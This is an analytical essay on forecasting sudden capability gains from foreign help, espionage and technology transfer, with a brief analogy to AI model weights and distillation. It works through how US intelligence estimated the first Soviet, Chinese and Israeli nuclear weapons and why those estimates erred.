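# Forecasting sudden capability gains from foreign help, theft and technology transfer

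## How can outside help make a capability jump?

Technology transfer is any movement of a finished product, production equipment, designs, materials or expertise from one party to another. The supplier may sell the technology, give it away or lose it through a leak or theft. GRID-Arendal's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer* lists industrial espionage, diversion by a buyer and reverse engineering among the routes that need no consent. A transfer can replace years of the recipient's own work. For example, Israel's nuclear programme in 1958 consisted of an atomic-energy commission and one small research reactor, according to Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009). France then built it a large reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium, handed over a weapon design, trained Israeli scientists and let Israeli observers watch French nuclear tests. By 1967 Israel could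 assemble a weapon. A forecast based only on what Israel had in 1958 would have left out the French reactor.

A nuclear weapon needs a core of fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, commonly by spinning uranium gas in very fast centrifuges. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and a reprocessing plant separates it chemically from the used fuel.

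Forecasters face the same difficulty with missiles, including intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs, with a range above 5,500 km), and now with AI. The closest AI equivalent of a finished weapon is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. A developer may publish them, which makes the model open-weight, or a thief may copy them. Distillation is a less direct transfer, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one without obtaining the stronger model's weights. The frontier is the best models at a given time, and a developer's lag is how many months it is behind them.

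### What can move, and what it leaves undone

Choi (2009), in *Technology Transfer Issues and a New Technology Transfer Model*, lists material, design and capacity transfer among the standard models of technology transfer. For forecasting, it helps to split capacity into plants and people. A supplier can then pass on four things: a finished product, the means of production, a design or other information, and people with tacit knowledge.

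A recipient of a finished product skips every step of making it. The recipient has the capability as soon as its crews can operate the product, but gains hardly any ability to make another. Weapons-grade material is a half-finished product. China gave Pakistan 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium along with blueprints, according to *Exporting the Bomb*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of Kroenig's 2010 book of the same name. A country given such material still has to build the weapon, but it can do so before its own enrichment plant works. Unlike a warhead, model weights cost almost nothing to copy, so the recipient can run as many copies as its hardware allows.

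When outside help supplies the means of production, such as a working plant, the recipient avoids building the plant and much of the trial and error that comes before it. Iraq, working largely alone from 1981 to 1991, failed with centrifuges, chemical enrichment, ion exchange and lasers before it settled on electromagnetic separation. The recipient still needs people who can run the plant. According to Kroenig, Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan for this reason until the enrichment plant they had supplied was fully operational. The transfer can also be a single machine. Export-control specialists use the term "keystone" equipment for the one special item that completes an otherwise ordinary production line.

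A country that receives a design from outside can skip the design work, but it still needs the factory, the material and the workmanship. For a first atomic bomb, a design may be one of the easier kinds of help to do without. In the "Nth Country Experiment", the subject of Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using only unclassified sources, and they produced a design. The Soviet Union got the plans early from the spy Klaus Fuchs but lacked nearly everything else. Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that it still needed four years to build a nuclear industry, slightly longer than the American wartime project had taken.

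Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and struggle to write down. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". In the 1930s any laboratory could read the Berkeley papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but many could not build one without hiring somebody who had worked on the original. Weapons design also depends on tacit knowledge. Dennis reports that an American laboratory needs about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that the United States had only 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War. Experts from abroad therefore shorten many steps, but the recipient's own staff still have to complete them.

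Dennis's most striking example is Livermore, which the United States set up in 1952 as its second weapons laboratory. Its designers had access to everything the first laboratory, Los Alamos, had written down, but their first two tests failed. This is weaker evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge than it looks, because Livermore was deliberately trying designs and materials unlike anything Los Alamos had built, and even skilled designers can fail with novel designs. Tacit knowledge also does not stay scarce for ever. PCR, a method of copying DNA, once depended on the one technician in each laboratory who could make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine to do it. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower and more expensive but probably does not stop it.

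*An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (US Defense Science Board, 1976) ranks 17 routes of technology transfer by how much know-how each one conveys. The ranking came from a task force of officials and executives from firms such as Texas Instruments and Boeing. Turnkey factories, which a supplier builds and hands over ready to run, ranked highest, along with licences that include extensive teaching. Engineering documents ranked in the middle. Product sales without operating data ranked near the bottom, because taking a product apart rarely reveals how its maker designed and manufactured it. The task force admitted that the ranking was arbitrary. It rests on the judgement of four panels, which covered airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, though the panels agreed closely. The ranking also leaves out the capability a buyer gains from the product itself, such as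 a missile it can use while learning very little about how to make one.

The task force thought active teaching worked when the recipient already had a clear, funded goal, competent people of its own, and an industry able to supply parts and instruments. It sketched how capability grows over time for countries in different positions. A country with a reasonable industrial base gains capability quickly on a "teaching path" if it gets active help, and more slowly on its own. A country with a weak base and no help gains it most slowly. The sketch has no line for a country with a weak base that gets active help, though much of the later argument about nuclear assistance concerns such countries.

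Kroenig defines sensitive nuclear assistance as help from a capable nuclear supplier state in designing and building weapons, or in acquiring significant quantities of weapons-grade material or plants that could make it. The term excludes research reactors, scientific exchanges, and the missiles and bombers that might carry a weapon.

### Adding up the steps

To estimate when a country will gain a capability, a forecaster normally lists the remaining steps, estimates how long each will take at the country's own pace, and adds up the times. Harney, Brown and colleagues (2006) did this in detail in *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon*. They divided the project into tasks, from refining yellowcake (concentrated uranium ore) to final assembly, and estimated the time, labour, energy and money each would take at normal and expedited speed. They then used project-management methods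 to calculate the earliest completion date at two levels of resources. They repeated the calculation with some steps removed, for instance because the country had acquired stolen highly enriched uranium metal.

Government agencies make such forecasts in intelligence estimates, which are formal written judgements about a foreign capability or intention. Many give two dates: the earliest possible date, which assumes every doubtful step goes well for the recipient, and the most probable date, which is a best guess. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a US estimate from July 1948 reproduced by Atomic Archive, gives mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a first Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. According to a scan at the National Security Archive, the analysts used American, British and Canadian experience to project forward from what they knew of the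 Soviet project. Evidence that a step was already complete could shorten the estimated time. In another document at the National Security Archive, the mid-1950 date takes account of signs that the Soviets had finished what looked like a plutonium extraction plant.

Suppose a country needs two years to design a weapon, three to build a plant for fissile material, two to produce enough material, and one to assemble and test the weapon. If it takes these steps one after another, it finishes at the end of year eight. Now suppose something arrives from abroad at the end of year one, when the country is halfway through the design.

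| What arrives at the end of year one | Work that remains | Finish, one step at a time | Finish, if design runs alongside the plant work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Rest of design, plant, production, assembly | End of year 8 | End of year 6 |
| A design | Plant, production, assembly | End of year 7 | End of year 6 |
| A working plant | Rest of design, production, assembly | End of year 5 | End of year 4 |
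| Fissile material | Rest of design, assembly | End of year 3 | End of year 3 |
| A finished weapon | None | End of year 1 | End of year 1 |

The right-hand column is closer to how a real project would run, with the designers working while other people build and operate the plant. In that column, the foreign design saves no time, because the country would have to wait for its material anyway. If the design had arrived after year two, it would have saved no time in either column.

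The table also assumes that the recipient can use whatever it receives. If the plant comes without trained operators, the country might take five years to produce its material instead of the expected two. Working one step at a time, it would then finish at the end of year eight, the same as with no help. If instead only experts come, and they halve the time for all remaining work, the seven remaining years become three and a half and the weapon is ready halfway through year five. In all of these cases, a forecaster who had published "year eight" would have added the durations correctly, but those durations assumed a country working alone.

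### The size of a jump and the odds of one

A discontinuity is a jump in capability equal to many years of progress at the earlier pace. This measure comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study by AI Impacts, a research group interested in whether AI will advance abruptly. If a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining two units a year, and now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts counts jumps of ten years or more. The foreign plant in the invented project would provide a jump of at most three years, well below that threshold, but a three-year error is serious in an intelligence estimate.

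A base rate is how often an event has occurred in a defined set of comparable cases. AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends and found that 12 of them, or 32 percent, contained at least one jump of a century or more of progress that stood clearly apart from the earlier trend. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so this base rate is at best an upper limit for technology in general. It also doesn't measure how often transfers cause jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events behind the large, clear jumps, including the first nuclear weapons and the first ICBM. These events advanced the world record, whereas a transfer advances only the recipient, usually to a level the supplier has already reached. Grace argues that someone following rocket speeds in the 1950s could plausibly have predicted the ICBM jump from the trend, but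 a forecaster can't predict a supplier's decision to help from trends in the recipient's own work.

A hazard rate suits an event that may come at any time. It is the chance per unit of time that the event occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. A constant hazard of 5 percent a year gives a 34 percent chance of at least one transfer over the eight years of the invented project. Whether 5 percent was a good estimate depends on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, but Kroenig counts only nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000.

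### Three forecasts that people run together

A question such as "will foreign help bring the bomb sooner?" combines three questions: whether a transfer will happen, whether outsiders will notice it, and what it will add.

Whether a country receives outside help depends largely on the supplier. Kroenig finds that states are more likely to give sensitive nuclear help to a country with which they share an enemy. A forecaster who looks only at the recipient's laboratories will miss this. Some recipients seek out foreign technology without waiting for an offer. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the Soviet Union had put vast resources into acquiring Western technology since at least the 1930s.

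Noticing a transfer depends on warning indicators, which are observable signs that are more likely if a transfer is under way than if it is not. The United States opposed an Israeli bomb, but by the time its intelligence agencies recognised how large Israel's programme was, it had few options left.

Even analysts who know about a transfer may be unable to tell how much it helps. The U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62*, from April 1962, describes China's nuclear and missile programmes as having relied heavily on Soviet help, but lists poor knowledge of the kind and amount of that help as a major source of uncertainty. The value of a transfer can remain disputed even in hindsight. Kroenig reports the belief that Pakistan would have had great difficulty designing its bomb without the Chinese blueprints. Dennis thinks the blueprints and the uranium China gave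 with them barely changed Pakistan's speed, because its engineers still had to learn how to build the device.

Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that a transfer can slow a recipient down. Montgomery distinguishes between gaining access to a technology, putting it into production, and fitting it into a country's existing systems. The main example is the centrifuge plans that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan stole from Urenco, a European enrichment company. The plans were incomplete, and Urenco had already abandoned the design. Montgomery cites an estimate by the scholar Scott Kemp that Pakistan needed six years to complete its centrifuge, while other countries needed an average of two for simpler designs of their own. Because the machines differed in difficulty, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the theft, but it gives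 reason to doubt the assumption that stolen plans save time.

Khan's later sales to Libya, Iran and North Korea also show that whether outsiders notice a transfer can affect how much it adds. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that he was shipping technology to Libya. They had penetrated his network deeply enough to track centrifuge parts from the factory to a ship in 2003, where the parts were intercepted. Knowledge of the same equipment later helped saboteurs attack Iran's enrichment plant. Because a transfer that outsiders notice can add much less than it would have in secret, a forecaster cannot treat the three answers as independent and multiply them.

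## Why did the Soviet bomb arrive almost four years before the CIA's most probable date?

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. For more than a year the CIA had named mid-1953 as the most probable date, which was 46 months too late. Even its earliest possible date, mid-1950, was ten months too late. American analysts knew that the Soviets had recruited German scientists and were mining uranium in Germany and Czechoslovakia, but not that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had sent Moscow a detailed description of its bomb. Espionage accounts for about half of the CIA's error at most, although it is the obvious explanation.

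### The estimates from 1945 to 1949

The first official forecast was one paragraph in ORE 3/1, an October 1946 survey of Soviet weapons programmes by the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), soon to be the CIA's estimating office. The office expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traced three years of revisions to this forecast and concluded that it became "more precise but less accurate".

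| When | Who | Forecast for the first Soviet bomb | How much too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | General Leslie Groves | 15 to 20 years away | 11 to 16 years |
| October 1946 | ORE | Between 1950 and 1953 | 4 to 52 months |
| June 1947 | US atomic intelligence analysts | January 1950 at the very earliest | 4 months |
| December 1947 | ORE | Almost certainly not before 1951, doubtful before 1953 | 16 months; 40 months |
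| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | 10 months; 46 months |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | By January 1951 | 16 months |
| 24 August 1949 | CIA | Same as July 1948 | 10 months; 46 months |

The 1946 range was wide, and its earliest date was only four months after the test. In December 1947 the analysts wrote that they could not estimate a probable date. Seven months later they gave President Truman one, but the added precision did not come from new evidence. In the same memorandum, which Atomic Archive reproduces, they told him that nothing received since December required a change in their argument.

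Better evidence arrived in 1949, but it didn't change the most probable date either. R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, described the July 1949 estimate as the first in which reliable intelligence supported what had been educated guesses. That intelligence included proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, which some reactors need. The analysts calculated that a country relying only on heavy-water reactors could not have a bomb before mid-1951, but the reactor that made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb used graphite instead.

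Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test, found that ORE repeated the mid-1953 date on 20 September 1949. The bomb had gone off three weeks earlier, and American aircraft had already collected its debris. In October the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that the error was only "a few months". He was counting from mid-1950, the earliest date the agency had thought possible. An agency that publishes two dates can choose afterwards which one to defend, but the Soviets had beaten both. The chairman then read out the mid-1953 date, and another senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate".

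Some outsiders predicted the date far more accurately. In June 1945 a committee of bomb-project scientists in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, told the Secretary of War that the Soviets would need three or four years at most. In November the chemist Irving Langmuir told the Senate that they would need three. Those forecasts put the first Soviet bomb between mid-1948 and mid-1949, slightly too early. According to Houghton, a historian of American atomic intelligence, most of the scientists who gave such warnings had studied or worked with Soviet physicists before the war. They were also campaigning for international control of atomic weapons, which was easier to justify if the American monopoly would be short. The prospect of a long monopoly helped the case of Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project and opposed international control.

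Historians still disagree about why the official estimates were so poor. In Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues' *Book Review Roundtable* discussion of Houghton's book, McDonnell stresses how hard it was to spy on Stalin's state, while Gallagher and Rovner blame the exclusion of scientists from government work after the war. Poor access cannot fully explain the poor estimates, since Franck's committee had no secret sources inside the Soviet Union either.

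### An American timetable and a shortage of ore

The analysts could see so little of the Soviet project that they measured it against the American one. Henry Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts, writes in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that the engineering officers on the staff first worked out the minimum time for each task and then judged how long the delays were likely to be.

In the June 1947 estimate, the analysts used the American timeline to calculate the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. They believed that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, a stage the United States had reached in December 1942, 31 months before its first test in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gave January 1950, which they called the absolute lower limit. They later came to believe that the pilot reactor had started in mid- to late 1947. Adding 31 months to the end of that year gives mid-1950,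 the earliest possible date in the 1948 and 1949 estimates.

The reactor had actually started on Christmas Day 1946. Adding the thirty-one months the Americans had taken gives late July 1949, one month before the test. Steury argues that American experience was not a valid timetable for the Soviet project, but it was almost exact for this stretch of the work. The match may be partly luck, since stolen information would have sped up the Soviet work and the damage from the war would have slowed it. Even so, the wrong start date for one reactor is enough to explain why the CIA's earliest possible date for a bomb was ten months late.

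The other 36 months of the error, from mid-1950 to mid-1953, are the delay that the analysts expected, mainly because they thought the Soviets were short of uranium. American ore was often more than 50 percent uranium, while Soviet ore could be as poor as 1 or 2 percent. The United States and Britain had been buying up foreign supplies, and from April 1946 export controls kept vacuum pumps and similar equipment from Soviet buyers. An ORE report of March 1948 assumed that these controls were working and that Soviet atomic plants were already running close to capacity.

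The figures for Soviet ore came from pre-war geological surveys. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, explains that the Soviet Union had not prospected for uranium by August 1945 and did not know where it would find enough. The pre-war figures were therefore low because hardly anyone had looked. By 1946 the Soviets were working deposits in the Urals, though Western analysts had no direct evidence of this, and had found very large ones in the Erzgebirge mountains in their zone of Germany. A country can also build a bomb with poor ore, although refining it takes longer.

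The analysts knew about the German mines. Arneson's note of July 1949 puts Soviet production at 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year, with more than four-fifths coming from outside the Soviet Union. But the analysts expected the Saxon deposits to run out in about a year. Soviet figures for 1951 show that about 200,000 people were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany.

The reasoning from ore to date was also weak, because the supply of ore limits how many bombs a country can make but is weaker evidence of when it can make the first. In July 1948 the analysts decided that Soviet reserves were larger than they had thought. They raised their forecast of the 1955 stockpile, to at most 20 bombs if the first came in 1953 and 50 if it came in 1950, but did not change the dates. The British committee also relied mainly on the shortage of uranium, but its date was January 1951.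 If the British meant this as a best guess and not as a limit, two allied services used the same shortage to reach dates 30 months apart.

The Soviet project did fall behind schedule. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific head, had first promised a bomb in 1947, and Lavrenty Beria, the secret-police chief who oversaw the work, had to tell Stalin that they would miss the date. Some of this reached Washington. According to the July 1948 memorandum, the lack of progress had seriously disturbed the highest Soviet authority in the summer of 1947. This fits what Holloway later learned, but the analysts admitted that they did not know the Soviet schedule, so they couldn't tell that a project badly behind its own plan might still be only two years from a bomb.

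### What the analysts made of outside help

By the end of 1945 the analysts knew that well over a hundred technicians had gathered around a few good German scientists to work on the Soviet atomic project. They followed these people largely by opening their letters home. But they judged that the Soviets' lack of high-grade ore cancelled any advantage from the Germans or from espionage against the American project. The British committee agreed. ORE's successors still saw no benefit from espionage in July 1950, after Fuchs had confessed and gone to prison.

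Groves had heard better advice in 1945. On 1 June, executives from the firms that had built the American plants told a government committee how long the Soviets would need to copy them. Some gave separate estimates for a Soviet effort with outside help. James Rafferty of Union Carbide thought that a gaseous diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by pushing it as a gas through fine barriers, would take at least ten years without American knowledge and at least three with it. Walter Carpenter of DuPont estimated at least four or five years for a plutonium plant, assuming that the Soviets already had the basic plans. George Bucher of Westinghouse thought that captured Germans might get a pilot plant for electromagnetic separation working in nine months, but that a full plant would take at least three years.

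These were rough guesses by men with a low opinion of Soviet industry, but they were fairly accurate. The first Soviet plutonium bomb exploded four years and three months after Carpenter spoke. The Soviets had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, about six years after Rafferty spoke, which falls between his two figures. Groves left such conversations more confident that the Soviets needed well over a decade. In 1948 he told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets could not build a bomb in less than ten years even with complete American blueprints. Houghton, writing in War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, calls this mirror-imaging, because Groves assumed that the Soviets would have to do everything the American way.

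### Thirty tons of calcium a month

The strongest evidence against the ore figures came from Bitterfeld, a chemical works in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 an engineer from the works told Western intelligence that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for the Soviets. By mid-January other sources had confirmed the report and put the Soviet requirement at 30 tons a month. American firms made only three to five tons a year for non-atomic uses, so Bitterfeld was to produce at least six times as much in a month as they did in a year.

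Calcium can be used to turn uranium compounds into metal for reactor fuel. It has to be extremely pure, because even traces of boron in the fuel absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. The Soviets wanted their calcium distilled, and the analysts found no ordinary industry that needed so much at that purity. During the war the Bitterfeld plant had sold about five tons a month of much less pure calcium to makers of radio tubes. In July 1947 a source inside the plant supplied a document showing that three rail cars of calcium had left for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where the German chemist Nikolaus Riehl was making uranium metal. Later that year an American laboratory tested samples and found the calcium good enough for reactor fuel.

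Thirty tons of calcium could produce about 60 tons of uranium metal. In their June 1947 report the analysts inferred that the Soviets were building two plutonium reactors with a combined power of 500 megawatts. They added that, by their older estimate of Soviet ore, there was too little uranium to run reactors on that scale. They kept the ore estimate and concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly.

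The calcium and ore estimates still conflicted two years later. By mid-1949 Bitterfeld had supplied enough distilled calcium to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal, but analysts estimated that the Soviets had enough ore for probably 850 tons and at most 1,320. The analysts compromised by assuming a single large reactor, either graphite or heavy-water. Lowenhaupt finds it odd that nobody used the calcium to choose between the two, since heavy-water reactors tolerate many more impurities than the Soviets were willing to accept.

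Lowenhaupt blames the failure on "hubris". It never occurred to him and his colleagues that their figure for Soviet uranium might be too low. Steury suggests that analysts with scientific training may have been uncomfortable with spies' reports, which would explain why they preferred geology. But by late 1947 the calcium evidence also included shipping papers and laboratory tests. A month after the test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, blamed estimates of uranium ore that rested entirely on pre-war geology.

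The calcium was good evidence that uranium was not holding the project back, and an expected uranium shortage was the main reason for adding three years. It would not have given the analysts a date, and it would have misled them about the power of the first production reactor, which was only 100 megawatts, though Soviet reactors may have reached 700 or 800 megawatts in total by the mid-1950s.

### How much of the error was espionage?

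Stolen information reached Moscow well before anyone there made much use of it. A secret British report that a bomb was feasible arrived in October 1941, but German armies were approaching the city and Beria suspected a trap, so the Soviets did not act on it for about a year. In May 1945, Beria and Kurchatov were still asking for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Stalin did not order a crash programme until two weeks after Hiroshima.

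Fuchs's reports from Los Alamos were more useful. He warned the Soviets, who then had no plutonium to measure, that plutonium fissions spontaneously, which makes it harder to use in a bomb. He also described the American plutonium bomb in detail. Yulii Khariton, the chief Soviet designer, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied it because they were under pressure to work quickly.

Holloway adds that the Soviets had physicists who could use the intelligence they were given. In 1941 Khariton and a colleague, working partly from a published British paper, calculated that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. Kurchatov could not reveal his sources to most of his staff, and his reputation for scientific intuition came partly from information supplied by spies. Holloway thinks the physicists could have gone ahead without the intelligence, though more slowly.

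Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project agree surprisingly well. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had sped it up by one to two years, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950). Georgi Flerov, a Soviet physicist who worked on the bomb, told an interviewer that the spies had saved one or two years at most, and later said 18 months to two years, according to an account published by Salon. Burr, citing Holloway's history, gives a year or two. Dean could not see Soviet records, and Flerov had never seen the stolen material. Flerov also had a reason to keep his figure low, because he resented the credit that the spies were getting. His figure was still close to Dean's, even though Dean was alarmed by Fuchs.

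Subtracting these savings from the Soviet project shows how much of the CIA's error would have remained.

| Help removed | When the test would have come | Error left against mid-1953 | Share of the error explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | August 1949 | 46 months | None |
| Espionage worth one year | August 1950 | 34 months | 26% |
| Espionage worth 18 months | February 1951 | 28 months | 39% |
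| Espionage worth two years | August 1951 | 22 months | 52% |
| Espionage worth two years and captured uranium worth one | August 1952 | 10 months | 78% |

The captured uranium was about 100 tons of oxide that Khariton and another physicist found hidden in a German town in 1945. Kurchatov estimated that it saved a year on the first experimental reactor. The last row of the table is an upper limit because it assumes that this also brought the bomb forward by a full year, and that none of that year overlapped with the time saved by espionage. Some overlap is likely, since Soviet teams worked on the design and the material in parallel. Even on these assumptions, the Soviets would have tested a bomb before mid-1953 without the uranium or espionage.

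The German specialists' contribution is harder to quantify. Riehl's group mattered most because the reactors needed its uranium metal, and the Soviet government made him a Hero of Socialist Labour after the test. Most of the others contributed little to the first bomb. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* reports that the groups on the Black Sea worked mainly on enriching uranium, but the first bomb used plutonium. The Soviets never adopted several of their methods. One group developed a barrier for gaseous diffusion, but it came into use only after 1950. When some of these Germans later reached the West, interrogators found their mathematics familiar and traced it to Fuchs's wartime papers.

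Nobody has measured how much the Soviets gained from knowing that a bomb would work. In September 1945, 300 scientists at Los Alamos cited this knowledge when they warned against using the American project as a guide to Soviet progress. A country that knows a bomb will work can skip many of the experiments that led to that finding. It can also justify a much larger effort. By 1951, more than 600,000 people, including miners, were working on the Soviet project. Hiroshima was public knowledge, so a forecaster could have allowed for its effect without knowing about Soviet espionage.

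The British forecast shows what a reasonable estimate might have looked like if it left out Fuchs's spying. The Joint Intelligence Committee did not allow for Soviet espionage, and its date of January 1951 was 16 months too late, about as much time as the spies are thought to have saved.

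## How well were later bombs built with foreign help foreseen?

China, Israel and Pakistan each got help that went well beyond what spies had brought the Soviet Union. Together they obtained an enrichment plant, a large reactor, a reprocessing plant, centrifuge drawings and weapon designs. Pakistan's centrifuge technology later went to Libya, Iran and North Korea, and North Korea helped Syria build a reactor. American analysts made forecasts for most of these countries, and the US government has declassified enough of those forecasts to compare them with what happened.

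### China

Soviet nuclear help to China began with peaceful research. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, argue from Chinese archives that Nikita Khrushchev agreed to it in 1954 because he needed Mao's support in a power struggle in Moscow. The Soviets supplied a research reactor and a cyclotron, prospected for uranium with the Chinese and trained their scientists. After Mao backed him again in 1957, Khrushchev extended the help to uranium enrichment, plutonium reprocessing, warhead design and missiles. Relations then soured, and in June 1959 the Soviets broke a promise to send a teaching model of an atomic bomb. Their last nuclear advisers had gone home by August 1960.

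American analysts knew by late 1960 that the help had stopped, though not how much the Soviets had already given. A note from that year, apparently from the State Department and held as a scan at the National Security Archive, gives 1963 as the most likely date for a first Chinese device, depending on the scale and pace of Soviet help. By April 1962, analysts thought a test was possible in early 1963 but would probably come later, perhaps by several years, according to the estimate in the U.S. State Department collection. Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, describes a similar draft from December 1962. The Air Force dissented, correctly predicting a test in 1963 or 1964.

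The next forecast depended on what looked like a small plutonium reactor at Baotou, which the Americans photographed from a U-2 in spring 1963. The analysts thought the reactor could not have started before early 1962. The fuel would need a year inside it, and the Chinese would need another 9 to 12 months to cool the fuel, extract the plutonium and make a device. The special estimate that the CIA (1963) issued in July therefore gave early 1964 as the earliest date, or late 1964 to 1965 if the Chinese had a normal number of difficulties. According to a State Department official who followed the drafting, most of the analysts privately expected it to take longer.

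The same analysts largely dismissed the gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou as a source for the first bomb. They knew the Soviets had helped build it, but only two of about 38 transformers were in place, and they calculated that making weapons-grade uranium would require at least twice the floor area of the main building. They concluded that Lanzhou could not produce weapons-grade uranium before 1966 and would more likely do so in 1968 or 1969. According to Burr, the plant was producing it by late 1963.

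A year later the forecast got worse. In August 1964 satellite photographs convinced the analysts that a 325-foot tower at Lop Nor, in western China, stood on a nuclear test site that could be ready in about two months. But newer photographs of Baotou suggested that the reactor there had started only in late 1963 or early 1964. The analysts allowed at least 18 months from then for a plutonium test, which made mid-1965 the earliest date. The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), dated 26 August, acknowledged that it was "incongruous" to prepare a test site without a device nearly ready. It attributed this to the remoteness of Lop Nor and the uneven progress of other Chinese projects, and on balance forecast no test before the end of the year. China exploded its first bomb at Lop Nor on 16 October, seven weeks later.

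Some people had judged the timing better. In September the Soviet ambassador told an American diplomat that the Chinese could test at almost any time, and a China specialist at the State Department also expected an early test. On 29 September Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced that an explosion might come soon. President Johnson could therefore tell the public in the White House's *Statement by the President on Chinese Communist Detonation of Nuclear Devices* (1964) that the test was "no surprise".

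The material in the bomb did surprise Washington. Technical evidence the Air Force collected after the test pointed to highly enriched uranium, and analysts could not work out where it had come from. The Defense Intelligence Agency correctly named Lanzhou in November. But in February, the CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1965) gave as its best guess that the Chinese had partly enriched the uranium at Lanzhou and finished by electromagnetic separation. The analysts still could not rule out that the Soviets had supplied the uranium.

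The July 1963 forecast therefore came close to the right date even though it was based on the wrong material, plutonium. Better photographs of Baotou then made the forecast date less accurate, because the first bomb did not depend on Baotou's plutonium. The analysts had noticed the transfer at Lanzhou four years before the test, but they underestimated what the Chinese could do with an unfinished plant after the Soviets left.

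Scholars still disagree about how much Soviet help contributed to China's bomb. Soviet leaders and scientists claimed it had saved China at least 15 years, which would mean China alone could not have tested a bomb before about 1979. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects the figure because the Soviets failed to deliver some of what they had promised and were vague about other items. Shen and Xia, who take a middle position, think the Soviet withdrawal set China back considerably but came too late to stop the nuclear program, because the Soviets had already helped China establish a full nuclear industry.

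### Israel

In October 1957, France agreed to supply Israel with a reactor and a plutonium plant, and in 1959 Norway sold Israel 20 tons of heavy water for the reactor. Construction began at Dimona, in the Negev desert, in early 1958, but the American government did not identify the site until late 1960. Cohen and Burr (2015), in *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*, consider this failure at least as serious as the later failures to foresee India's nuclear tests of 1974 and 1998.

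The Americans had received several clues. In April 1958 the head of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission told an American diplomat that Israel was planning an "experimental" reactor. US intelligence assumed he meant the small research reactor that an American company was building at Soreq. In June 1959 the Norwegian foreign ministry told an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission about the heavy water, but the memorandum never reached senior officials in Washington. Another report about the Negev site arrived in mid-1959, but analysts discounted it because it also contained plainly untrue information.

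American officials finally learned about Dimona through conversations. In late July 1960 an employee of the company at Soreq told the American embassy that, according to an Israeli oil executive, the French were building a 60-megawatt reactor near Beersheba. The report took weeks to reach the nuclear specialists in Washington, and their follow-up questions were sent with routine priority. In September an Israeli official told the American ambassador during a helicopter tour that the site was a textile plant. In November Henry Gomberg, an American nuclear engineer advising the Israelis, concluded from talking to them that they had a large secret project, and reported it.

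An official post-mortem in January 1961 blamed the failure on poor sharing of information and poor follow-up. The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* quotes its finding that parts of the intelligence community had had revealing information since April 1958. The investigators thought that analysts could have understood the project at least a year earlier. Dino Brugioni, who worked at the CIA's photographic centre, recalled that interpreters had marked the site as probably nuclear from U-2 photographs in 1958. He said that President Eisenhower saw the pictures and did not react. The post-mortem does not mention U-2 photographs. If Brugioni was right, the failure was partly due to Eisenhower not wanting to know about the project.

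Once the analysts had recognised the reactor, they forecast its output reasonably well. On 8 December 1960 they predicted that Israel would produce some weapons-grade plutonium in 1963 or 1964, and possibly as early as 1962. Israel had a weapon by mid-1967, which is plausible given that forecast, because it still had to extract the plutonium and build the device.

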